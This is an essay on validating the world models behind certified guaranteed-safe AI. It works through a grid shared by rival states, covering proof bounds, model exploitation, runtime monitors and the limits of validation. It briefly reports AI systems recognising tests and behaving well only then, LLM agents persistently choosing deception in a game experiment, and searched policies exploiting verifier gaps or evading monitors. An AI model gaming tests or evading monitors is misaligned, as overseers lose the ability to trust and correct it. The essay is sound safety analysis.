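# Validating the world models behind internationally certified guaranteed-safe AI

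## What a guaranteed-safe AI certificate says and what it assumes

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Today developers mostly test a system and report what went wrong. Under these proposals, they would also provide a certificate, which is a proof that the system keeps to a stated safety rule, or that the probability of breaking the rule stays below a stated number. Others could check this proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and its usual definition. Every such proof is about a mathematical description of the world, so an international agreement that relied on certificates would also need states, including those that distrust each other, to accept a common description. No international body has certified such a description so far.

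The case for proofs starts from the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles on roads like the ones it drove. That figure may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that high-stakes systems need an argument that covers untested situations, which requires a model of those situations.

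### The three parts

Guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model and that produces the certificate.

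Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It might show that a controller never issues a command above a certain size, but not that nobody gets hurt, because that depends on what the commands do outside the software.

In the guaranteed-safe proposals, the world model is separate from the AI system, and people other than its makers should be able to inspect it. Much of the AI industry instead uses "world model" to mean the internal representation of its surroundings that an AI system learns. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) examines world models in this second sense.

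The definition sets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, erring where feasible toward including too many possible effects. The model need not be complete. For example, a model for preventing blackouts can ignore the price of bread but must include everything that can cause a blackout.

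In an appendix, the same researchers put the definition into symbols:

- The AI system is a policy π, which takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation: m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).
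- The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding disaster.
- The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range.

### A power grid shared by two rivals

Dalrymple and colleagues single out power grids, among other applications. Suppose two rival states share a grid and want an AI controller to run it, adjusting power stations and switching lines from second to second. A blackout would hurt both, but each suspects the other might use the controller to cause one. They agree to switch the controller on only with a certificate that the probability of a large blackout, say one that cuts off more than a tenth of customers, stays below 1 in 1,000 in any year.

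For the electrical core of the model they could borrow from existing work. Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, set out the equations for a standard test grid with 39 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. The two states would need that much and a good deal more:

- Lines. In the simplest approximation, the power flowing between two buses is proportional to the difference in their voltage angles. This assumes small angle differences, constant voltages and no electrical resistance.
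- Generators. The usual equation is M dω/dt = −Dω + p_m − p_ℓ − p(θ), where ω is the deviation from normal frequency, M the machine's inertia and D its damping. The machine speeds up when its turbine supplies more power (p_m) than the local load (p_ℓ) and the rest of the network (p(θ)) draw from it, and slows down when it supplies less.
- Loads, and the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.
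- Protection relays, which automatically disconnect a line or a generator when current, voltage or frequency leaves a set range. They save equipment, but by removing one line after another they can also spread a blackout.
- Weather, which drives demand, wind and solar output, and damage to lines.
- Operators in two control rooms, who can override the controller, misread an alarm or follow orders from their capitals.
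- Attackers, with an explicit statement of what they can and cannot reach. Each state will have the other in mind.

Engineers have good equations for the machines, but nobody has comparable ones for how a tired operator or a hostile intelligence service will behave, so the proposals rely heavily on methods for representing what is unknown.

### How a vague model can still be sound

Verification means showing that a system satisfies a formal statement within a model, for example by proving that the controller always keeps the frequency above 49 hertz in the equations of the grid model. Validation means gathering evidence that the model describes reality well enough for its intended use, for example by comparing the frequency the equations predict after a power station fails with the frequency that meters recorded. Arms controllers use "verification" differently. In *Mechanisms to Verify International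 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), it gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. The two states would need verification in both senses, as well as validation.

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If electricity demand tomorrow will be between 30 and 50 gigawatts, a model that allows anything from 20 to 60 is a sound overapproximation. A forecast of 41.3 gigawatts is far more precise but almost certainly false. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50. Such a model can be right without being exact, and if it is right, a proof that relies only on that bound also holds.

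Roughly, the formal condition compares two ways of getting a coarse description of the grid a moment from now. The first is to let the real grid run and then describe the result in coarse terms. The second is to describe the grid in coarse terms now and then run the coarse model. The model is sound if every outcome possible under the first method is also possible under the second.

If the model is vague and allows too much, the verifier may fail to prove the limit, and the two states get no certificate even for a controller that would have done well. Leaving out a real behaviour is worse, because a dangerous controller can then get a valid certificate. Good performance does not show that a model is sound. The same essay describes a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulator where three extra springs represented the contact between soft rubber and ball. This was good enough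 for the robot to beat most human players, but the simulator had no certified bound on its error.

Nondeterminism is one way for a model to represent what its builders do not know. The model allows several behaviours without assigning them probabilities, so the proof must cover all of them. For example, the grid model could let an operator take any action that the control room permits, and the verifier would have to prove that the blackout limit holds for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour in general, because a transparent model that predicted people accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Nondeterminism also suits the modelling of attackers, who choose their moves after studying the defences.

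A credal set is a set of probability distributions used together when no single one can be justified. Suppose meteorologists put the yearly chance of a severe ice storm between 5% and 20%, and in the model such a storm leads to a large blackout at most 0.4% of the time. If storms were the only danger, the worst case would be 0.2 × 0.004, or 0.8 in 1,000, and the controller would pass. If one state's meteorologists insist on an upper end of 30%, the worst case becomes 1.2 in 1,000 and the same controller fails. Both calculations are correct, and the verifier cannot determine which group of meteorologists is right.

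### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if its builders succeeded. A probabilistic causal model here is a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached.

| Level | World model | On the shared grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design of the system | The controller learns from past operation, and nobody writes down what that takes for granted |
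| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network imitates the grid's logs; engineers can run it but cannot read it |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | An AI system proposes many accounts of how faults spread; testers check that the standard engineering models get enough weight |
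| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers from both states go through every equation and probability |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A proof derives the line and generator equations from electromagnetism and mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | A proof shows that the controller never issues a command outside a fixed list, whatever happens around it |

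Most learned simulators are at Level 1, and accuracy does not move them to a higher level. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a network trained on ten years of grid logs could predict ordinary days very well and still be useless when relays start tripping in sequence.

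Researchers are actively working on the middle levels. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that machines learn from data but people can also analyse formally, and points to existing methods for measuring how far a learned abstraction departs from what it abstracts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British programme, includes work on a shared language for maintaining formal world models and checking certificates. Level 3 looks like the natural target for two states that both want to read the model.

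Level 4 relies on undisputed physics, such as electromagnetism, but building and verifying such models takes enormous computation. The models also need facts that cannot be deduced from physical law alone. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity, which depends on the state of human cells. On the grid, the corresponding facts are which lines are out for repair and how each relay is set.

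Level 5 uses no world model, so it can only certify properties that hold in every possible world, such as "the controller never sends a command outside this list". It can't certify "no large blackout", because in some possible world a storm brings down every line. A real certificate would mix levels, which the framework permits, using stronger models for engineered parts and weaker ones for social behaviour. For the shared grid, it might use level 4 for the wires, level 3 for the weather, and nondeterminism for the people.

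### Why treaty designers are interested

A proof can be checked without trusting whoever produced it. Finding one may take enormous effort, but checking it is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Each state could write its own checker and run it at home. The check would be just as reliable if the proof came from a rival's engineers or from an AI system that neither side trusts. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because each state could confirm that the others were not diverting nuclear work to military use. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties to a treaty capping AI training could safely raise the cap, and suggests that a council of experts might ask for progress on AI with provable guarantees.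 Finke also warns that even a clearly defined condition may fail because the signatories cannot produce evidence that all of them trust. Scher and Thiergart list provably safe AI among treaty mechanisms, rating its feasibility "medium" and estimating in 2024 that it would take 3 to 15 years.

### A valid proof about the wrong grid

If engineers in both capitals run their checkers and both accept the proof, they know that the controller keeps the blackout risk below the limit on the grid that the model describes, but they have learned nothing new about the real grid. The four objects in the formal definition are all mathematical, and the requirement that the model cover every relevant effect appears only in the prose version. The formal definition therefore places no condition on m that a checker could test. A model that omitted ice storms would pass, and would probably make the proof easier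 to find.

Ajeyemi and colleagues met a small version of this problem. For their simplified 39-bus model, they computed a "tube" that provably contains every path the grid can take when loads vary within given bounds. They then simulated 30 such cases, with sudden load changes at two buses, in a much more detailed model. The paths stayed largely inside the tube, but at the one bus with a grid-following inverter, the frequency left it for about a tenth of a second just after the disturbance. The proof was correct, but the simplified model leaves out the fast dynamics of the circuit that such an inverter uses to track the grid's frequency, and the researchers expected the mismatch. It was brief, but many protection relays can act within a tenth of a second. The researchers also checked the tube against a second simulation rather than a working grid, and neither model includes relays, weather,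 operators or attackers.

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI stress that its guarantees apply to a model of the world rather than to the world itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but none about the physical landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes the point and offers three replies. First, the model has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be exact. Second, a runtime monitor can compare observations with the model during operation and trigger a fallback when they disagree. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and guaranteed-safe AI at least writes them down.

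The first reply is correct but incomplete, because the two states would still have to establish soundness, and widening a variable's range does not account for a cause that the model lacks. The monitor helps only if it detects the disagreement in time and the grid has a safe fallback, since nobody can simply switch off a grid's controller. The third reply is the strongest, because people can challenge written assumptions in a way that they cannot challenge a neural network's learned behavior.

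Rival states, though, must still trust each other about the assumptions, even though the proof was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Much of the model depends on information that only one side has, such as the condition of its power stations or the settings of its relays. If one state misreports the current at which its relays disconnect a cross-border line, the proof remains valid and both checkers accept it, but the line still trips.

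## What model error does to a guarantee in theory

A misreported relay setting is one error in one model. How much such errors weaken a guarantee depends on their size, which is hard to estimate from observations. Given an estimate, working out the effect is mostly probability theory, and the resulting guarantee is weaker than the small failure probabilities on a certificate suggest.

### Errors that build up

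Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose engineers have proved that a controller satisfies a safety specification over n time steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the controller satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As long as the model has been right at every step so far, the real grid has only done things that the proof covers, so harm requires at least one model error.

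| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

If a model is right 99.99% of the time, the guarantee falls to about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. Keeping it at 0.99 over 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million per step. If the controller of the shared grid acts once a second, 10,000 steps last less than three hours. The two governments wanted a blackout risk below 1 in 1,000 for a whole year, or about 31.5 million seconds. Even if the proof ruled out all risk inside the model, the error rate would have to stay below about 3 in 100 billion per second.

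These figures are lower bounds, and the real grid may do much better. A model that misjudges the frequency by a thousandth of a hertz is strictly wrong, but the error doesn't cause an outage. Engineers could lower ε a great deal by counting only the errors that matter, but they would need another model to tell which ones do.

The bound also requires the error rate to stay below ε at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. If engineers know only the overall rate for each step, the guaranteed figure drops to 1 − nε, which is zero for 10,000 steps at an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Any probability of harm that the proof allows inside the model adds to the risk from model error.

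The condition that causes the most trouble is that the error bound ε must hold in the grid states the controller actually reaches. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a rigorous version of the bound that makes this condition clear. They treat the model and reality as two probability distributions over states, and measure their overlap by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and summing the results. If the distributions for the next step never differ by more than ε, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^t remains after t steps. Older proofs added up the errors from each step, so over long horizons their bound on the misplaced probability exceeded 1.

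A two-state grid shows that the bound can be exact. In the model, a grid with its lights on keeps them on forever, but the real grid goes dark with probability ε each second and stays dark. The model is nearly perfect at every step and the proof of "no blackout" is valid for the model, but the probability that the real lights are still on after n seconds is exactly (1 − ε)^n. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example of this kind to show that nobody can tighten their bound without further assumptions.

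Their theorem requires the error limit to hold in every state and under every policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers systems that learn by trial and reward with the help of a model, notes that such a worst-case limit is hard to achieve or even assess. Many analyses therefore use the average error on data from an earlier policy. But *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the error has to be small in the states that the new policy visits in the real environment. On the grid, ten years of logs from human operators who kept every line well below its rating can be enough to estimate ε well at those loads, but they are of very little use for estimating ε when a controller runs the same lines at 98% of their rating.

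### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

The per-step bound suits a model that is basically right and occasionally off. A certificate can also fail because the model was unsound from the start. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote about exactly this problem in assessments of very unlikely catastrophes. When a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, they argue, it gives the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding what to do needs the total:

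P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Here X is the disaster and A is the event that the argument is sound. Suppose a certificate puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its world model is unsound and a 1 in 100 chance of harm if it is. The first term is about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the certified figure. Using a better proof to tighten the certificate to 1 in a trillion would barely change the total. Ord and colleagues' example uses 1 in 1,000 for both unknown terms and gets a total of about 1 in a million.

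Nobody knows these terms precisely, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The analysis put the risk of one kind of planetary disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

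Formal proof helps with part of this. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument (A) into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). The probability that the argument is sound is then P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C). A machine-checked proof pushes P(C) close to 1. This is a real gain, since one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results, but the proof does not raise P(T) or P(M | T).

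When the report's figure is one in a billion, extra uncertainty suggests a higher risk, because almost any other value is higher. For middling probabilities, the risk could just as well be lower than the report's figure. The argument therefore has less force when the probabilities are larger. An extra 1 in 100,000 hardly matters for the shared grid, which has a limit of 1 in 1,000. The governments would have to worry if they thought the model had, say, a 5% chance of missing something important and the grid a 10% chance of a large blackout in that case. The total would then be about 6 in 1,000.

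Ord and colleagues argue that the doubt can shrink, even if it never goes away, in reply to the objection that every new argument might be flawed too. If a second argument independently reaches the same conclusion, both must fail before the conclusion loses its support. If two governments built separate models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in a million, provided the failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because both governments' engineers read the same textbooks and use similar simulation software, so they are likely to leave out the same things.

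### Three ways for a grid model to be wrong

A model can have the right equations but a wrong parameter. Suppose the engineers estimated the grid's inertia when more heavy generators were running, and the true value is now 20% lower. After a power station fails, the frequency begins to fall 25% faster than in the model, so the controller has less time to respond than it had in the proof. Using a range of values for the parameter handles this kind of error well. If the model allows any inertia in an interval that includes the true value, the proof holds.

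A model has the **wrong structure** when no choice of numbers makes its equations right. For example, the proportional rule for power lines treats power as proportional to the difference in voltage angle, but on an ideal line without resistance, power follows the sine of that difference. At 10 degrees the two differ by about half a percent. At 60 degrees the proportional rule overstates the power by 21%. Beyond 90 degrees a larger angle carries less power, which can make parts of the grid lose synchronism. A straight line has no maximum, so the model cannot represent this danger whatever slope the engineers choose.

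**Unmodeled effects.** The model leaves out a cause or a pathway. Suppose it includes storms that bring down power lines but omits the gas supply to power stations. A cold spell then freezes equipment at the gas wells, and several stations stop at once with every line intact. The model has no variable for gas, so it can't represent this failure even though its equations are correct and its intervals are wide enough.

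Ord and colleagues describe a disastrous case of the last kind. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

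The difference matters because more data corrects only some errors. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) call a class of models misspecified when it does not contain the true process, so even its best member is somewhat wrong. A learner with unlimited data then settles on the least wrong model in the class. They tested this in a game with AI models from six families. An honest action earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, so honesty had the higher expected score once the chance of getting caught passed 45%. Agents whose prompts restricted them to very low estimates of that chance kept deceiving almost every time, even as the actual chance approached 100%. This is what the theory predicts when the class excludes the truth, but because the prompts dictated the agents' beliefs, the result may show obedience as much as learning.

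### Why optimisation finds the errors

The errors discussed so far affect a system only if it happens to encounter them. A system that searches for high-scoring policies is more likely to encounter errors that inflate a policy's score, because the search favors policies that exploit them.

Suppose the grid model is accurate in 9,999 of 10,000 logged situations. In the remaining one, a cold night with a line out for repair, it wrongly shows that a neighbouring line can safely carry 130% of its rating. Human operators never load the line that far, so the error hardly affects the test results. But in the model, this situation combines cheap power with no danger, so a search for the cheapest safe way to run the grid will select a controller that schedules repairs for cold nights. The error will then occur every week in winter instead of once in 10,000 situations.

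Choosing the controller with the lowest estimated risk can make a model understate that controller's risk, even when no strange situations are involved. For example, 1,000 candidate controllers might all have a true blackout risk of 1% a year, while the model's estimates are right on average but scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.35%, which understates the chosen controller's risk by a factor of almost three.

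Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of systems that plan inside a learned model. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) define a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. They prove that any continuous range of policies contains such a pair unless the model and reality rank all the policies identically or one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because, if the small changes to a policy that most improve its score in the model are not the ones that most improve it in reality, some small change raises one score and lowers the other. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not rule out such pairs.

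A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, so the researchers also ask how far ahead a planner can look before reversals above a chosen size become possible. As a rule of thumb, the planning horizon should stay below the square root of the tolerated reversal divided by ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a tolerance equal to the most a policy can earn in one step, the safe horizon is about 100 steps. At the same tolerance, a horizon of 10,000 steps needs an ε of about 1 in 100 million. The theorems cover only systems with finitely many states and actions, but they make clear that a search depends on whether the model gets comparisons right, whereas test accuracy measures how close the model is to reality on average.

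In practice, model error sometimes does little damage. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little gap between predicted and actual scores on a simulated control task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners were too optimistic, but found no sign that the more aggressive optimiser exploited the model more.

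A verifier makes even the most aggressive search harmless if the model is sound, because the proof then covers everything the real grid can do. But if the model has a hole, the search will tend to find it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 candidate controllers is truly safe, while 1 in 1,000 is dangerous in a way the model cannot represent. The verifier passes both kinds and rejects the rest, so ten of every eleven certified controllers are dangerous. The rarer safe controllers are, the worse this ratio becomes. A commenter on *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early outline of the approach by David Dalrymple (davidad), objected that whatever can find such a policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

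### Sound abstraction

The most thorough defence is a sound overapproximation, also called a sound abstraction. Its formal condition fits on one line. Let X be the states of the real grid and f its dynamics, which take each state to a probability distribution over the next one. Let A be the coarse states of the model and g the model's dynamics. A relation a connects each real state with the coarse states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

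f ; a ⪯ a ; g

where the semicolon means "and then" and ⪯ means "allows nothing beyond". The left side runs the real grid and then describes it, and the right side describes it and then runs the model. Suppose the coarse states are normal, low and critical frequency. If a real grid at 49.6 hertz, which counts as low, can drop to a critical 48.9 within one step, then g must allow a move from low to critical.

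The condition is attractive because if it holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. In the earlier bound, ε is then zero, so (1 − ε)^n stays at 1.

Overapproximation widens the range of outcomes that the model allows. If uncertainty about the grid's frequency grows by 1% per step and nothing pulls the frequency back, the range after 1,000 steps is about 21,000 times as wide as at the start, and the model no longer rules out any frequency. Grids do have controls that pull the frequency back, so the range need not grow this much. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a biological example of a useful overapproximation. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it proposes checking every protein that the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This avoids simulating a whole body,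 but it would reject some helpful gene therapies and accept a virus that kills wheat. A critic who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed-safe framework replied that it is "risible" to claim that non-trivial sound overapproximations are feasible at all.

That seems too harsh for engineered systems, where designers can choose components that are easy to bound. The deeper difficulty is that nobody has written down f, the real grid's dynamics, so nobody can prove that the condition holds for the real grid. Engineers can prove that a coarse model soundly abstracts a finer one, and that the finer one abstracts one finer still, but they cannot prove that the last model in the chain soundly abstracts the grid itself.

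### Proofs that cover many models at once

If engineers can't fully trust any single model, they can prove the limit for the worst case in a set of models, called a credal set. In the discussion of davidad's outline, one reader described this as a set that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". The hope is that if the set is broad enough, at least one model in it will reveal the harm a dangerous policy would cause.

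*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) shows how this can prevent exploitation. The method uses logs of how an environment responded to actions to build a set of probabilities compatible with the data for each situation. It then computes the highest risk across all of these probabilities and every controller that a safety filter would allow. Since the bound holds for all such controllers, a more capable one can't exceed it by searching for exploits, and operators can switch to a new AI system without redoing the calculation. But the theorem assumes that a list drawn up beforehand includes every possible outcome. If relays can trip in an order that isn't on the list, the certificate offers no protection against it.

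Wide sets also make it harder for any controller to pass. Suppose the engineers' best estimates for the grid are a 10% yearly chance of a severe storm, a 5% chance that relays then misbehave, and a 10% chance that operators then fail to contain the damage. The product is 0.5 in 1,000, and the controller passes. If each figure could be up to twice as high, which is a modest allowance for storms and tired operators, the worst case is 20% × 10% × 20%, or 4 in 1,000, and the same controller fails. The three figures may not all be able to reach their worst values together, but someone would have to justify excluding that combination. With a few more such factors, it may be that no controller passes, including the human operators who run the grid today.

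Each hazard the two governments add makes the set of models more likely to include an accurate one, but leaves fewer controllers to choose from. A negotiator who wants the project to go ahead will be tempted to remove hazards until a controller passes, even though passing is no evidence that the removed hazards aren't real.

### Short horizons and fallback controllers

Since errors build up over time, engineers can get a stronger guarantee by certifying a system for a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and then either verifying it again or moving to a safe mode. With ε at 1 in 10,000, a guarantee over 100 steps is 0.99. A shorter period also takes less computation. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that reasoning over longer horizons can greatly increase the computation that such guarantees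 need.

Renewing the certificate does not by itself stop risk from accumulating. A hundred periods of 100 steps are still 10,000 steps, and 0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.37 again. The short horizon helps only if people use the breaks between periods to find and correct errors before they do damage. Short-horizon checks can also miss slow harm. A controller that runs transformers slightly too hot can pass every hourly check for ten years while the insulation ages.

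*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses another way to avoid the build-up of error, which is to predict the final outcome directly instead of simulating each step. Such a predictor's error does not multiply with the number of steps. For a safety certificate, the loss would outweigh this benefit, because without the intermediate steps an auditor has nothing to inspect and a monitor has nothing to compare with observations.

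Runtime monitors are more promising. If a monitor detects 99% of model errors in time for a safe fallback to take over, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step effectively falls to 1 in a million, the rate needed for a 0.99 probability of staying safe over 10,000 steps. The black-box simplex architecture, for example, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one. The verifier only has to look about two steps ahead and show that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, instead of proving that the advanced controller will always be safe. The simple controller takes over when it is about to lose the ability to recover.

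A certificate depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks part of that condition while the system runs. The critic who found overapproximation laughable thought monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, which would be fair if the guarantee were unconditional.

How much this helps depends on the kind of harm:

- A monitor cannot react to what it does not measure. If no sensor records the temperature of a transformer's insulation, the readings can agree perfectly with the model while the transformer fails.
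- Detection is useless once the damage is irreversible. On a grid, a cascade of relay trips may be over before any fallback can act, and a leaked pathogen or a stolen file cannot be called back at all.
- The fallback has a world model too. Dalrymple and colleagues want backup systems to rely on weaker assumptions about their surroundings, which helps, but if the same unmodeled frost stops the gas supply, both controllers lose the same power stations.
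- False alarms have a cost. A monitor that checks every second and errs once in a million checks hands over control about 32 times a year for no reason, and each handover carries some risk.

The 99% figure also assumes that the monitor misses errors at random. A policy found by aggressive search may tend to make exactly the errors the monitor misses, because training never penalised them.

### Are explicit assumptions enough?

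Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI at least writes its assumptions down. They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does by any other means. They add that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate models are possible wherever such planning is possible.

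The point about planning is weaker than it seems, because a system carrying out a plan only needs to be right about the path it takes, and it can correct itself along the way. A safety proof requires a model that is accurate for every path that matters. An attacker who wants to black out the grid needs only one weakness, so the engineers must have modelled them all. Even if the AI system contains an accurate model, people may be unable to read it.

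Other methods also don't need quite the same assumptions. If engineers run the controller for a year on a small, isolated part of the real grid, the trial includes the gas supply even if nobody thought of it, but the engineers must assume that the future will resemble the trial. The proof covers storms that didn't happen that year but misses causes that nobody wrote down. This is a good reason to use both. A failed proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe, or that nothing else could provide assurance.

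Writing assumptions down clearly helps reviewers find errors in a model's parameters and structure. An engineer from the rival state can read "inertia is at least this much" and disagree. But an unmodeled effect doesn't appear in any written assumption, so the engineer has no statement about it to dispute. In practice, every world model relies on the unwritten assumption that nothing it leaves out matters, and this assumption is the hardest to check.

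The history of the Brookhaven collider analysis supports both sides of this argument. The analysis set out its reasoning openly and relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. According to Ord and colleagues, the collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark (later a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*) and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have observed its destruction. They repaired the argument and found a risk even lower than the original estimate. They could do this because the reasoning was open, but the experts who read it had missed the problem for five years.

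## How far observation can validate a model

The experts who read the Brookhaven analysis were checking an argument on paper. Engineers can also compare a model with what happens. The bounds on a certificate take the model's error rate as given, so they depend on such comparisons. The two governments that share a grid have years of logs and could run trials, but it is much less clear how low an error rate they could establish that way.

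### What a good fit leaves open

The best-known sceptical answer comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994). In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, they argued that nobody can show that a numerical model of a natural system is true, or even that it accurately represents the real processes. One of their main concerns was the models for a proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

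A natural system is open, because it depends on inputs that nobody fully knows, whereas a piece of mathematics is closed, because everything that bears on the conclusion is on the page. To model groundwater, engineers need to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but they can measure this only where they drill, and drilling everywhere would change how the water flows. The power grid is also open, because nobody knows how every motor and air conditioner will respond when the voltage sags.

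A model can fit the data well and still be wrong. Suppose a grid model predicts that the frequency will dip to 49.7 hertz when a certain power station fails. Even if the station fails and the frequency dips that far, the model may not be right, since other models may predict the same dip. Errors can also cancel. A model might overstate evening demand and wind output by 500 megawatts each, and so get the balance right on every windy evening in the logs. On the first still evening, it will be wrong by 500 megawatts.

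Modellers often guard against this by fitting a model to half of the data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually matches the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test data become part of the fitting. They conclude that observations can confirm a model only by degrees. Additional observations strengthen the confirmation, especially when they are varied.

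Scientists disagree about how much this matters. Rykiel (1996) noted that some writers on ecological models consider validation essential while others consider it impossible. Much of the dispute is about what "validation" means. Defenders of validation usually reply to the sceptics that it only has to show that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. The Sandia National Laboratories team that studied how to validate repository models took this view, and the purpose in their case was to show compliance with federal regulations.

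The reply is reasonable, but evidence of adequacy covers only one purpose and one range of conditions. Evidence that a grid model is good enough for scheduling power stations doesn't show that it is good enough for a proof about blackouts. Somebody also has to decide what counts as adequate. Oreskes and colleagues object that meeting the regulations helps only if the regulations are adequate, and that people may relax a criterion when a model cannot meet it. A regulator can settle such questions within one country, but two rival states have no common regulator, and the one that wants the controller more will prefer the looser standard.

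The logical argument rules out certainty, but a certificate doesn't need it. The governments would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large blackout each year, so they need to know how much observation it would take to support a claim that the risk is that low.

### How long a clean record has to be

If something fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is therefore an upper limit on p with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

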